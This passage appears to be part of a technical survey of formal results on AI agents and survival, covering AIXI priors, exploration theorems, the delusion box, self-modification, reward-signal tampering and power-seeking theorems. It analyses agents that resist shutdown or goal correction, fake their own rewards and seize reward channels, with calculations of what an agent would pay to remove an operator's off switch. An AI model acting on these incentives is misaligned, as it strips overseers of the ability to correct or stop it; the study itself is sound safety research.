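Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps. If there are two actions, 0 and 1, every program on their special machine begins with m extra bits, one for each step, which determine whether the environment receives the agent's action or the opposite one. All patterns of bits have equal weight, so on average the agent's actions make no difference to its percepts. Every policy therefore has the same value, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides what the agent does, including whether it walks off a cliff.

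These constructions prove that bad priors exist, but not that a designer would be likely to choose one. Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural machine. One might require that a machine can run ordinary programs with only a few extra bits. The machine for the indifference prior fails that test because it needs m extra bits, but the machine for the dogmatic prior needs only about −log₂ ε, or about 7 bits when ε = 0.01. Describing the dogmatic machine on an ordinary one takes roughly as many extra bits as describing π and ε, which isn't many for a policy as simple as "always stay".

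Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards before it knows much, so its early choices depend on its prior, and those choices then prevent it from gathering evidence that would correct the prior. In ergodic Markov decision processes, however, where an agent can always get from any state to any other, a Bayesian agent whose effective horizon grows without limit does eventually act optimally. But these environments can't include death, because death is a state the agent can't leave.

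### Agents that explore enough to learn everything

The obvious remedy, making the agent explore more, is dangerous to the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that explores enough to guarantee good behaviour everywhere will also be destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

Their result concerns asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value still available to it, with probability 1. The weak version requires only that the average gap shrinks to 0. Both standards compare the agent only with what it could still achieve, so an agent counts as optimal even if its past mistakes have left it in a trap where nothing it does matters.

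Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the environments are proper measures, so percepts never stop. Destruction is therefore an event in the agent's history, such as every later reward being 0. Cohen and colleagues add a "No Heaven" assumption that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the true environment, meaning the agent never reaches a situation where it can expect nearly maximal rewards from then on.

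They prove from this that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything, over and over. Suppose the agent keeps returning to the edge of a cliff and has tried a certain manoeuvre there five times, but never tries it again. A second environment could match the true one until the sixth attempt and then pay a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable and fits the agent's history as well as the true one does. If the agent never made the sixth attempt, it would fall short of the best policy in the second environment forever, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It must therefore make a sixth attempt and, by the same argument, a seventh, an eighth and so on.

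The agent will eventually be destroyed if it keeps getting into recognizable situations in which some computable plan of fixed length would destroy it with a probability of at least δ. It will carry out that plan infinitely often, and its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − δ)^n, which shrinks to 0 as n grows. Otherwise, such opportunities stop arising, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, they prove the slightly weaker result that either the agent is destroyed or such opportunities no longer make up a positive share of its time in the long run.

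"Incapacitated" is too harsh a word for some of the cases it covers. Suppose an agent keeps improving its defences, so that the most dangerous plan available to it has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it this year, 0.1 per cent next year, 0.01 per cent the year after, and so on. The chance eventually falls below any fixed δ > 0, so destruction has become inaccessible in the technical sense, even though the agent is more capable than ever. Cohen and colleagues accept that an event can become inaccessible for "esoteric reasons" unrelated to real incapacity, and they leave destruction undefined partly for that reason. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the agent lasts.

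*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, an agent that explores more when it expects to learn more, and proved that it is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. Whether any agent with an unbounded horizon can achieve this remains open. Before this result, Leike and Hutter had listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, citing an earlier theorem. BayesExp, which is weakly asymptotically optimal, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. Leike and Hutter object that it has to take actions it knows are very likely to be "extremely costly or dangerous".

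AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5, while the second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50 per cent credence that the second action will never give a reward. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from always taking the first. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its estimate of the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.455. The agent never tries the second action again, even though it might start giving rewards at the next step.

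Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring like this, given what happens to agents that keep exploring. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the action. If its horizon is bounded, it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring to the mentor approaches 0. But the mentor must know which experiments are fatal, or at least avoid them, so Mentee's survival still depends on knowledge it can't safely acquire by itself.

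### The anvil objection

Critics of AIXI have argued that a robot running it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it treats itself as outside the world it acts on. None of the environments AIXI considers represents its choices as the output of a computer that an anvil could crush. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the general problem of agents that are part of the world they act on and must reason about themselves as physical systems made of parts.

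AIXI also can't put itself on its list of possible environments, because the list includes only lower semicomputable environments and AIXI is not lower semicomputable. Meulemans and colleagues point out that if AIXI meets a second AIXI, its true environment may therefore not be on the list. Theorems 9 to 11 assume that the true environment is on the list, so they don't apply in that case.

The objection contains two separate claims, that AIXI can't represent its own death and that it won't learn in time that the anvil is deadly.

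The first claim is too strong. A comment in the online discussion *the problem with aixi* notes that AIXI does consider histories that end, because its list of programs includes ones that loop. AIXI can also predict a black camera image and rewards of 0 forever after the anvil lands, which by Theorem 5 has the same value as death.

AIXI can represent some kinds of damage as well. For example, a computable environment can include a blow to the robot that swaps its controls, so that choosing "left" moves it right. But AIXI can't represent damage to its own decision-making, because it assumes that it will keep choosing the best action whatever happens to the computer. If engineers override its choices, standard AIXI treats the substituted actions as its own and doesn't learn from the difference between those actions and what it would have chosen. One possible fix is for the agent to recalculate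 what it would have done at each past step. It could then notice that its arm did something else whenever engineers tampered with the computer, and infer that crushing the computer would be worse.

Wyeth and Hutter discuss more thorough repairs. Reflective AIXI expands the list to include programs that can consult a special oracle, some of which are environments containing agents like itself. They consider this an excellent approach, but the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to its own hardware. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Joint AIXI predicts actions and percepts with a single distribution, so it treats its own actions as evidence about the world. This predictor can fail to learn a simple copying rule when an adversary chooses the actions.

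The second claim, about learning in time, doesn't depend on how the agent represents itself. Suppose a program in which the anvil ends all reward is ten bits longer than one in which the anvil does nothing. Before any evidence, the first program has about a thousandth of the second's weight. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the rest of the agent's life is worth 100 points, so a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing it lowers expected reward by about 0.1 points. AIXI would drop the anvil for any gain above about 0.1 points.

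AIXI would still need a reason to expect some gain, since it doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. The agents that Cohen and colleagues studied wouldn't need one, because their guarantee requires them to try everything. Even with a perfect model of their own hardware, they would drop the anvil sooner or later if they kept getting the chance. The objection therefore applies more directly to them than to AIXI.

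According to a summary in *the problem with aixi*, Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice, because an agent will form a model of itself by watching its actions through its camera. It would see an arm move whenever it chose a certain action, and might notice that a knock blurs the picture. Engineers could also lower the agent's reward when it suffers minor damage, much like pain. The agent could then use a simple theory that explained all this to predict that a heavier blow would do more harm, and so learn to avoid the anvil without first being crushed.

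This reply is plausible for dangers that give some warning, but Theorem 10 counts against it for dangers that don't. An agent whose picture blurs after a knock has evidence that knocks do damage. But if a risk leaves no trace unless it kills, the agent's estimate of that risk can only fall the longer it survives.

An operator with an off switch may be a danger of this kind. Suppose that each day there is a 1 per cent chance that the operator shuts the agent down permanently. With a reward of 1 per day and γ = 0.99, the rest of the agent's life is worth about 50 points, because the same risk returns every day. AIμ would therefore give up about 0.5 points to remove a single day's risk. A learning agent that began with equal weights on this operator and on one who never uses the switch would give up about 0.25 points on the first day. After 300 days without a shutdown, it would give up only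 about 0.02 points, unless it had other evidence, such as seeing the operator switch off other robots.

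## Arguments about agents whose own code can be changed

An operator can also get rid of an agent by installing a different program on its machine. The machine still receives percepts and chooses actions, but the new program may not pursue the old one's goal. The computer scientists Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring modelled this kind of death in two 2011 papers. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, the environment can read the agent's program but not rewrite it. The agent is mortal because it might change itself into something that can no longer optimize its utility function. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the environment can also rewrite the program.

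At each step of this second model, the agent outputs an action and its choice of program for the next step. The environment returns an observation and the program that will actually run next, which may differ from the agent's choice. The environment holds the program's text, but an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs the program, so computation never stops.

Ring and Orseau define a survival agent for comparison with other agents. Its utility is 1 at every step when its program is still the original one and 0 otherwise, so its only intrinsic goal is survival.

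This definition of death has odd consequences. Death can be temporary, as when the environment in one of their examples deletes the program for one step and then restores it. Every edit also counts as death, so a survival agent would refuse even a bug fix. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau asked how anyone could identify an agent as a single entity once it can copy itself and spread over many computers and robots. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring dropped the outside device and let the environment perform all the agent's computations. The problem is then to find the initial contents of a block of memory that lead to the future with the highest utility, and those contents can change later.

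### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau also let the agent tamper with its own inputs. They split the environment into an inner environment, which represents the real world, and a "delusion box", which every observation passes through before reaching the agent. The box runs a small program that the agent supplies as part of its action. At first this program leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can make it output anything, including the highest possible reward.

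A reward-seeking agent will do this once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1:

value of using the box > P × 1

value of not using it < P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

The agent therefore uses the box whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and may use it at lower values. If honest work yields a reward of 0.6, this threshold is about 71 per cent. It is so high because the comparison makes the worst-case assumption that, if there is no box, an agent that tries to use one gets nothing and an agent that works honestly gets the maximum reward.

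### Statement 6, step by step

An agent that can give itself a reward of 1 forever has only one thing left to lose, its ability to keep doing so. In their Statement 6, Ring and Orseau claim that the optimal reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. They present their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs, and this one covers a special case with four conditions:

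- Only two programs are possible, the original and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action, always chooses itself as the next program and makes the box output a reward of 0.
- The original program can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step, at no cost.
- True information about the inner environment still reaches the agent alongside the faked reward, so faking does not blind it to threats.
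- The agent knows its environment completely.

Both agents look the same number of steps ahead and give each step equal weight. If their utilities also agree at every step, they rank all plans the same way and make the same choices. The reward-seeking agent's utility is its reward, so Ring and Orseau need to show that the reward is 1 exactly when the original program is in place. They do this in two steps.

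The reward is 1 if the original program is in place. The program can set the box to 1, and an optimal program would not choose a lower value.

*If the reward is 1, the original program is in place.* Otherwise the simpleton would be acting, and the reward would be 0.

The argument's timing is off by one step. The survival agent's utility at step t depends on the program that the environment returns at step t, but the argument uses the program that acted at step t, which the environment returned one step earlier. A reward-seeking agent that looks n steps ahead therefore matches a survival agent that looks n − 1 steps ahead. With a horizon of one step, the reward-seeking agent gets its reward of 1 whichever program comes next.

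A more important weakness is that the argument depends on the reward that follows replacement. Suppose the simpleton set the box to 1 instead of 0. The original program would still guarantee a reward of 1, but a reward of 1 would no longer imply that the original program was in place, so the second step would fail. The reward-seeking agent would be indifferent to replacement, while the survival agent would resist it as much as before.

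The simpleton's reward is the death value in this model. If it is d, and the agent faces a risk p of permanent replacement with H steps left on its horizon, removing the risk is worth:

to the reward-seeking agent: p × H × (1 − d)

to the survival agent: p × H

With a 10 per cent risk and 50 steps left, both agents would give up 5 points when d = 0. When d = 0.8, the reward-seeking agent would give up only 1 point, while the survival agent would still give up 5. Statement 6 therefore shows that an agent with an instrumental interest in survival can behave like one with an intrinsic interest, but only when replacement brings the worst possible reward.

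LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a related case, in which an agent can get an extremely high reward by turning itself into a simpleton, and an agent that maximizes utility does so. The delusion box makes such offers less attractive. An agent that earns 0.6 per step without the box would gain by becoming a simpleton that receives 0.9 per step forever, but an agent that already uses the box to give itself 1 per step would lose.

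Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would behave like the fully informed one, and identically in the limit. But their argument for Statement 5, that a learning survival agent will stop exploring in some environments, gives a reason to doubt this. If an action has repeatedly led the environment to delete the agent's program for a step, the agent eventually stops trying it and never finds out if it later becomes harmless. An agent that knew the environment would notice the change, so the two could behave differently forever.

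### Agents that seek goals, predictions or knowledge

Ring and Orseau define three other agents by what they value. A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, which can happen only once, and each step of delay halves the value. If a sequence of three observations is enough to show success, but actually reaching the goal takes eight steps, the agent will fake the observations, because faking them is worth 1/8 and reaching the goal is worth 1/256.

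This agent cannot fake its observations and watch for danger at the same time. Ring and Orseau expect it either to find a safe state first, perhaps by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, or to pursue its goal in the inner environment. They conclude that goal-seeking agents also come to resemble survival agents. But their definition suggests a weaker conclusion, because the agent gets utility for reaching its goal only once. After three faked observations, nothing it does can increase its utility, so it no longer has a reason to protect its program.

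A prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input. It can use the box to feed itself an easy sequence, which it then predicts perfectly. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will behave much like a survival agent, but to get this result they change the simpleton. The new simpleton passes on the raw observations of a complex world, which are hard to predict. With the original simpleton, the box would produce the same output forever, so the predictions would soon be perfect without the agent, and the agent would lose almost no utility by being replaced.

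A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. If ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environments consistent with its history h, its utility is −ρ(h), which rises towards 0 as observations eliminate alternatives. It counts this utility only at a single step a fixed distance ahead. The delusion box is of little use to it because, as Orseau explained to MIRI, an agent can't gain new knowledge by inserting signals into its own inputs when it already knows what it inserted. For the same reason, it sees no value in jumping into a trap where every later observation would be the same, although an agent that only wanted to predict its future might do so.

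The 2011 version works only in deterministic environments and can mistake noise for information, so it might watch television static forever. Orseau said that a later design he developed with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter avoids this.

Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 7 that a knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent. Their argument uses a simpler agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation surprises it. They assume that after the agent's program is replaced, every input is a predictable 0. Surprise then requires the original program, so the agent has a reason to protect it. But the original program does not guarantee surprise, because an intact agent learns nothing in a place where its observations are predictable. (The arrows in the text are wrong for these two implications, but the reasoning is clear.) Such an agent may accept some danger to reach a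 more informative place, while a survival agent would have no reason to go there.

Ring and Orseau keep observations coming after replacement. If death instead ended the history and counted as 0, their knowledge-seeking agent would prefer death to any life. This is an inference from their definitions, not a result they state. Suppose the environments that fit its history have a total weight of 1/8, and exploring could reduce this to 1/64:

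utility if it explores = −1/64

utility if a simpleton replaces it and learns nothing more = −1/8

utility if its history ends and death counts as 0 = 0

The agent would resist replacement but prefer its history to end, as AIμ does under negative rewards by Theorem 8. The definition also conflicts with Ring and Orseau's general requirement that utilities lie between 0 and 1. A later paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), meets that requirement by using 1 − ρ(h). The added 1 works like a reward offset, making exploring worth 63/64 and death the worst outcome.

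### Three ways to judge a change of goal

A survival agent wants to keep its exact program, whereas Omohundro's argument is about an agent keeping its goal. He reasoned that an agent will do this because a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. Everitt and colleagues formalized this argument and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent calculates value.

In their model, each action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time, and it knows what each change does. They compare three kinds of agent:

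- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function and takes into account that its changed self will choose the actions.

Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it earns an average of 0.6 per step by playing well. After the edit it has no reason to play well, and its careless play would earn 0.1 per step under the original utility function. If γ = 0.9 and it can make one last good move as it edits, the realistic agent's value for editing is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15.

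| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the edit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Edits |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.15 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each agent. For the hedonistic agent, no policy has a higher value than always choosing the utility function that returns 1. For the ignorant agent, replacing one self-modification with another does not change a policy's value, so the agent may damage itself by accident. They count it as self-modification when a Mars rover runs into a rock and breaks its own computer. An ignorant rover would see the lost time and the dented wheels but not the loss of its ability to decide. They note that agents built on a dualistic picture of the world, in which actions never affect the agent itself, are typically ignorant. AIXI has such a picture, so this risk of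 accidental self-damage is the anvil objection in another form.

Their theorem about realistic agents supports Omohundro. If the agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will act optimally by the original utility function in every situation that actually arises. At each step of the proof, an optimal agent compares possible successors by how much of the original utility it expects them to bring. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so a successor that would choose badly after any percept lowers the expected total, and the agent does not choose it.

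The theorem allows the agent's code to change. A realistic agent can install a faster program that makes equally good choices, while a survival agent would treat this as death. The realistic agent's behavior fits Bostrom's view that agents care more about keeping their final goals than about surviving.

Bill Hibbard had already proved that some optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that the same is true for ignorant agents, so Hibbard's result offers little protection. Their own theorem covers every optimal policy, but it applies only to perfect optimizers that foresee the results of each change. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows that the guarantee fails for agents that sometimes choose suboptimal actions, because each bad edit can make later bad edits more likely.

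Everitt and colleagues also expect a realistic agent to resist if its designers gave it the wrong utility function and want to correct it, because the correction lowers its expected utility as measured by its current function. This is a comment on the theorem rather than a part of it, since only the agent can make changes in their model. The agent might also edit itself to stop learning new values or to stop exploring, if that learning or exploration lowers its expected utility.

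Everitt and colleagues worry most about hedonistic agents. They write that such an agent would, at worst, care only about surviving to keep enjoying its deluded rewards, but that it might instead not care whether anyone shut it down. They leave open which would happen, but the answer depends partly on the death value. In their model percepts never stop, so shutdown has to appear as a sequence of percepts, such as an endless black image. A utility function that returns 1 for every history returns 1 for that one too, so the agent loses nothing by being off. It becomes a survival agent only if something makes being off worth less than 1, for example if utility stops accumulating after shutdown. The agent with the delusion box differs in this respect, because it keeps its original utility function and needs a program that continues to fake the input.

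### Agents that intervene in their own reward

A realistic agent that keeps its utility function can still cheat. If the function equals the latest reward, the chess-playing agent could leave the function unchanged and hack the chessboard program so that it always reports a win. Everitt and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem does not rule this out. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would do something similar.

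Suppose people send an agent a large reward whenever something about the world satisfies them, and leave the agent to work out what that is. The agent might conclude that the reward depends on the state of the world, or on whether the signal is sent. BoMAI's designers tried to resolve this ambiguity by penalizing memory use. The ambiguity lasts as long as nobody interferes with the signal, but the agent can test the two explanations by tampering with it. If the reward follows the signal, the agent has found a way to get the maximum reward.

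Cohen and colleagues rely on six assumptions. Four of them lead to the intervention:

- The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
- It has no strong initial bias towards the explanation that its designers intended.
- Testing the two explanations costs little, whichever is true.

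The remaining two concern whether the agent could make its control secure. One is that an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably achieve anything that theoretical arguments don't rule out. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a weaker one in any winnable game.

The assumption about cost matters a great deal. Suppose honest work pays 0.6 per step. A test brings 1 forever if the reward follows the signal, and otherwise brings 0 for one step, after which the agent goes back to work. If w is the probability it gives to the signal explanation, the test is worthwhile when:

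w + (1 − w) × γ × 0.6 > 0.6

The threshold for w is about 13 per cent when γ = 0.9 and about 1.5 per cent when γ = 0.99, so a patient agent needs very little suspicion to run the test. But if a failed test led operators to shut the agent down for good, w would have to exceed 60 per cent whatever the agent's horizon. Operators who detect tampering quickly and respond firmly could make the assumption false, at least until the agent learns to test undetected.

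Once the agent controls the signal, its reward can't rise any further, and it can only improve its chance of keeping control. Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips had the same incentive to keep checking its work, but a small disadvantage was enough to outweigh it. An agent that already gets the maximum reward at every step has no better use for its resources, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing control is worth pursuing. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude, under two assumptions, that the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food.

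Critics object that a system trained with rewards need not want reward. In the discussion of Michael Cohen's follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022), one commenter compares such a system to a monk. The monk might realize that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but refuse them because they would change what he cares about. The commenter accepts that an advanced agent would form the hypothesis about the signal, but doubts that the agent would act on it.

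Cohen replies that if the agent refines its idea of success according to the rewards it observes, and then pursues success, it is optimizing reward, whatever its deeper motives. He compares this to predicting what would happen if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, which doesn't require knowing why Snowden wanted to. He also concedes that the wording of the assumption about hypotheses doesn't make clear that the agent deliberately models where its reward comes from.

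The reply works for AIXI, which maximizes reward by definition. For a trained system, the reply assumes the point in dispute, because the system may have formed a fixed idea of success during training and stopped adjusting it to the reward. The monk behaves like a realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' sense, since he judges the drug by his present values. Even so, such an agent might seize the reward signal to stop training from changing its goals, as the researcher Quintin Pope has suggested. It would then aim to freeze or disconnect the signal rather than set it to the maximum.

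The same commenter accepts that advanced agents may interfere with their rewards but doesn't see how catastrophe follows without further assumptions. The assumptions about rich actions and winning games are meant to provide that link, and they are much harder to check than the claim about ambiguous evidence. In his essay, Cohen narrows the conclusion by defining "sufficiently advanced" as capable of taking over the world if it wanted to. He does not expect human-level systems to pose this danger, except by helping to create more advanced ones.

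Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem and their main concerns about each. The agent could be myopic, with a short horizon like BoMAI's. It could imitate people instead of maximizing reward, infer people's goals from their behaviour, or be averse to risk. It could also use quantilization, which means picking at random from the better options in some trusted set instead of always taking the best.

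The reward range matters here too. If rewards run from −1 to 0 and death is still worth 0, the best signal the agent could send itself is 0 at every step, which is no better than death. It therefore has no reason to defend the signal against someone who wants to switch the agent off for good. It would still defend the signal against someone who wanted to keep the agent running and restore its true rewards.

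## Theorems about most reward functions

All the results so far concern an agent with a particular goal or reward scheme. Someone who doesn't know what goal a future system will have needs results that cover many goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the best-known theorems of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). They kept the environment fixed, varied the rewards, and asked whether staying alive is optimal for most reward functions.

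### Shuffling the rewards

The environments in these theorems are Markov decision processes with finitely many states. The chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the latest action, whereas AIXI's environments can depend on the entire history. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent receives as reward whenever it is in that state. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. Like AIμ, the agent knows its environment and acts optimally.

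Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average value an agent could reach from it, taken over many possible reward functions R:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest discounted sum of rewards that the agent can get from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does, and the factor in front turns the rest into an average per step. If each state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

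These figures depend on the distribution. If the only reward function considered gives 1 to the terminal state and 0 to all others, death is the most powerful position. To make a claim about "most" reward functions without choosing a distribution, Turner and colleagues take one reward function and list every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. By their definition, most reward functions favour living over dying if, for every starting reward function, at least as many reassignments favour living as favour dying.

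Suppose an agent can die or settle permanently in state A or state B, and each of these three outcomes gets a different one of the rewards 5, 2 and 1. Of the six possible assignments, dying is best in the two that give death the 5, and living is best in the other four. The general proof takes each assignment in which dying is best and swaps death's reward with A's, which produces an assignment in which living is best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so living is best in at least as many assignments as dying.

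This count gives every reassignment equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers choose some reward functions more often than others and usually try to choose good ones. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

### Patient agents and hurried ones

The main theorem concerns γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future, so only the states in which it ends up matter. If the agent can reach a terminal state and at least two other states where it could remain forever, most reward functions make it best to avoid the terminal state. Turner and colleagues apply this to a position in Pac-Man where moving left means immediate death. Most reward functions over the game's states favour another direction, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

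Another theorem holds for every γ from 0 to 1, but it requires the options after one action to include an exact copy of the options after the other, with the same timing. If one action leaves the agent dead at the next step, the action that keeps it alive must let it settle in some other state just as quickly. Real environments will often not meet this requirement, because a surviving agent usually has to pass through other states before it can settle.

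The effect of such a delay is easy to calculate. Suppose that living takes the agent through a passage state, with reward c, to a choice among n permanent outcomes, the best of which has reward M. Death has reward d, and all the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1:

value of dying = d

value of living = (1 − γ) × c + γ × M

share of reward functions that favour living = (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × n/(n + 1)

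With ten outcomes, this share is about 91 per cent when γ = 1, 87 per cent when γ = 0.9, and 70 per cent when γ = 0.5. When γ = 0 it is 50 per cent, because the agent compares only the two possible next states. A longer horizon increases the share of agents that prefer to survive, whereas in the earlier calculations it increased how much reward a given agent would give up to survive.

Turner and colleagues prove that an action leading to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1, because power changes continuously with γ. They don't prove which action is optimal at these values of γ, and they leave connecting power to what optimal agents do for future work.

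That gap matters in some cases. Suppose survivors must go through two passage states before they choose among ten outcomes, and a reward function gives 0 to one state and 1 to all the others. When γ = 1, living is better if death has the 0, and otherwise the agent is indifferent, so more assignments favor living than dying. For any γ below 1, dying is better whenever either passage state has the 0, so two assignments favor dying and only one favors living. This reversal comes from the ties at γ = 1. If all the rewards differ, the original count holds once γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on how far apart the rewards are.

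A route with more power isn't always the best one for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example where one route leads to three possible permanent outcomes, and another leads more directly to two of those. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ approaching 1, the first route has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But in two thirds of cases the direct route reaches the best outcome, so the agent takes it.

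### Letting death's reward vary

The pairing argument only works if the reward for death can be swapped with the reward for any other state. When death means that percepts stop, as in a semimeasure, death has no reward to swap, and its value is 0 whatever the other rewards are.

Suppose, for example, that a patient agent can die or choose among n permanent outcomes, with no passage states. The outcomes' rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from some range. If death's reward is drawn the same way, death is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 rewards, so living is best with probability n/(n + 1). If death's reward is fixed at 0, living is best whenever at least one outcome has a positive reward. The table gives the share of reward functions that favour living.

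| Death's reward | Range of the other rewards | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn like the others | Any | 50% | 75% | 90.9% |
| Fixed at 0 | 0 to 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed at 0 | −1 to 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed at 0 | −1 to 1 | 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% |

In the first row, a reward offset shifts death's reward along with the others, so the range makes no difference. In the other rows, the range can matter more than the number of options. Ten thousand outcomes are no better than one if all have negative rewards, as Theorem 8 describes for AIμ.

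The argument from options works again once some positive rewards are possible, provided there are enough options. If b is the fraction of the range that lies below 0 and n is the number of outcomes open to a living agent, living is best for a share 1 − b^n of reward functions. When 99 per cent of the range is negative, that share is about 10 per cent with ten outcomes, 63 per cent with 100, and almost 100 per cent with 1,000. But this calculation assumes that the rewards are independent. A designer who penalises the agent for every step lowers the rewards of all the living outcomes together, and adding options then does little to make living the best choice.

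Fixing the reward for death at 0 can reverse the ranking by power. If the other rewards lie between −1 and 0, the best of n outcomes averages −1/(n + 1), which is less than 0. A dead agent would then have more power than a living one by Turner and colleagues' definition.

None of this contradicts their theorems, which assume that the terminal state is like any other. Martin and colleagues' Theorem 5 shows how to turn missing probability into such a state, but that state must have a reward of 0. Swapping its reward with another state's creates an environment that no longer corresponds to the original semimeasure.

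Which assumption is more realistic depends on the goal. An AI that wants a factory to produce paperclips could assign any value to a world without itself, so letting death's value vary seems reasonable. An agent that values only the rewards it receives gets nothing after death, so death has a fixed value, and the reward range its designer chooses determines how living compares with it.

### Counting deaths and counting histories

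The count also depends on how finely the model distinguishes outcomes. In Turner and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, each "game over" state shows the final positions on the board, so there are many different deaths. Their theorem shows that most reward functions favour avoiding one particular immediate death, but an agent that avoids it may still die another way later. If a patient agent can reach 90 kinds of death and ten permanent ways of living, and the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, it ends up dead under 90 per cent of reward functions. If the model treats all 90 deaths as a single state, that figure falls to 9 per cent.

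Turner found a similar sensitivity when he extended the argument to goals that depend on the agent's history. Suppose an agent first decides whether to live or die, and then presses one of two buttons three times. While it is alive, its screen shows the latest button pressed. After it dies, the screen stays black whatever it presses. If all the possible outcomes have different values, and every assignment of those values is equally likely, the share of goals that favour living depends on what counts as an outcome:

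| What the goal values | Outcomes if alive | Outcomes if dead | Share that favour living |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| The sequence of screens | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| The sequence of screens and presses | 8 | 8 | 50% |

In the last row, a dead agent has as many outcomes available as a living one, because each sequence of presses counts as a different outcome even when the presses have no effect. Turner concluded that, in a deterministic environment, goals of this kind produce no general tendency to survive. An agent with a randomly chosen goal of this kind would appear to twitch at random.

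This is the setting closest to AIXI, whose histories contain both actions and percepts. But Wyeth and Hutter also let a history stop. If it stops when the agent dies, the agent makes no more presses, so death has only one outcome while living has eight, and 89 per cent of goals again favour living. Turner's result therefore relies on modelling death as a trap in which the agent keeps choosing actions. The choice between a trap and a stopped history matters here because death's value can vary; it makes no difference when death is worth 0.

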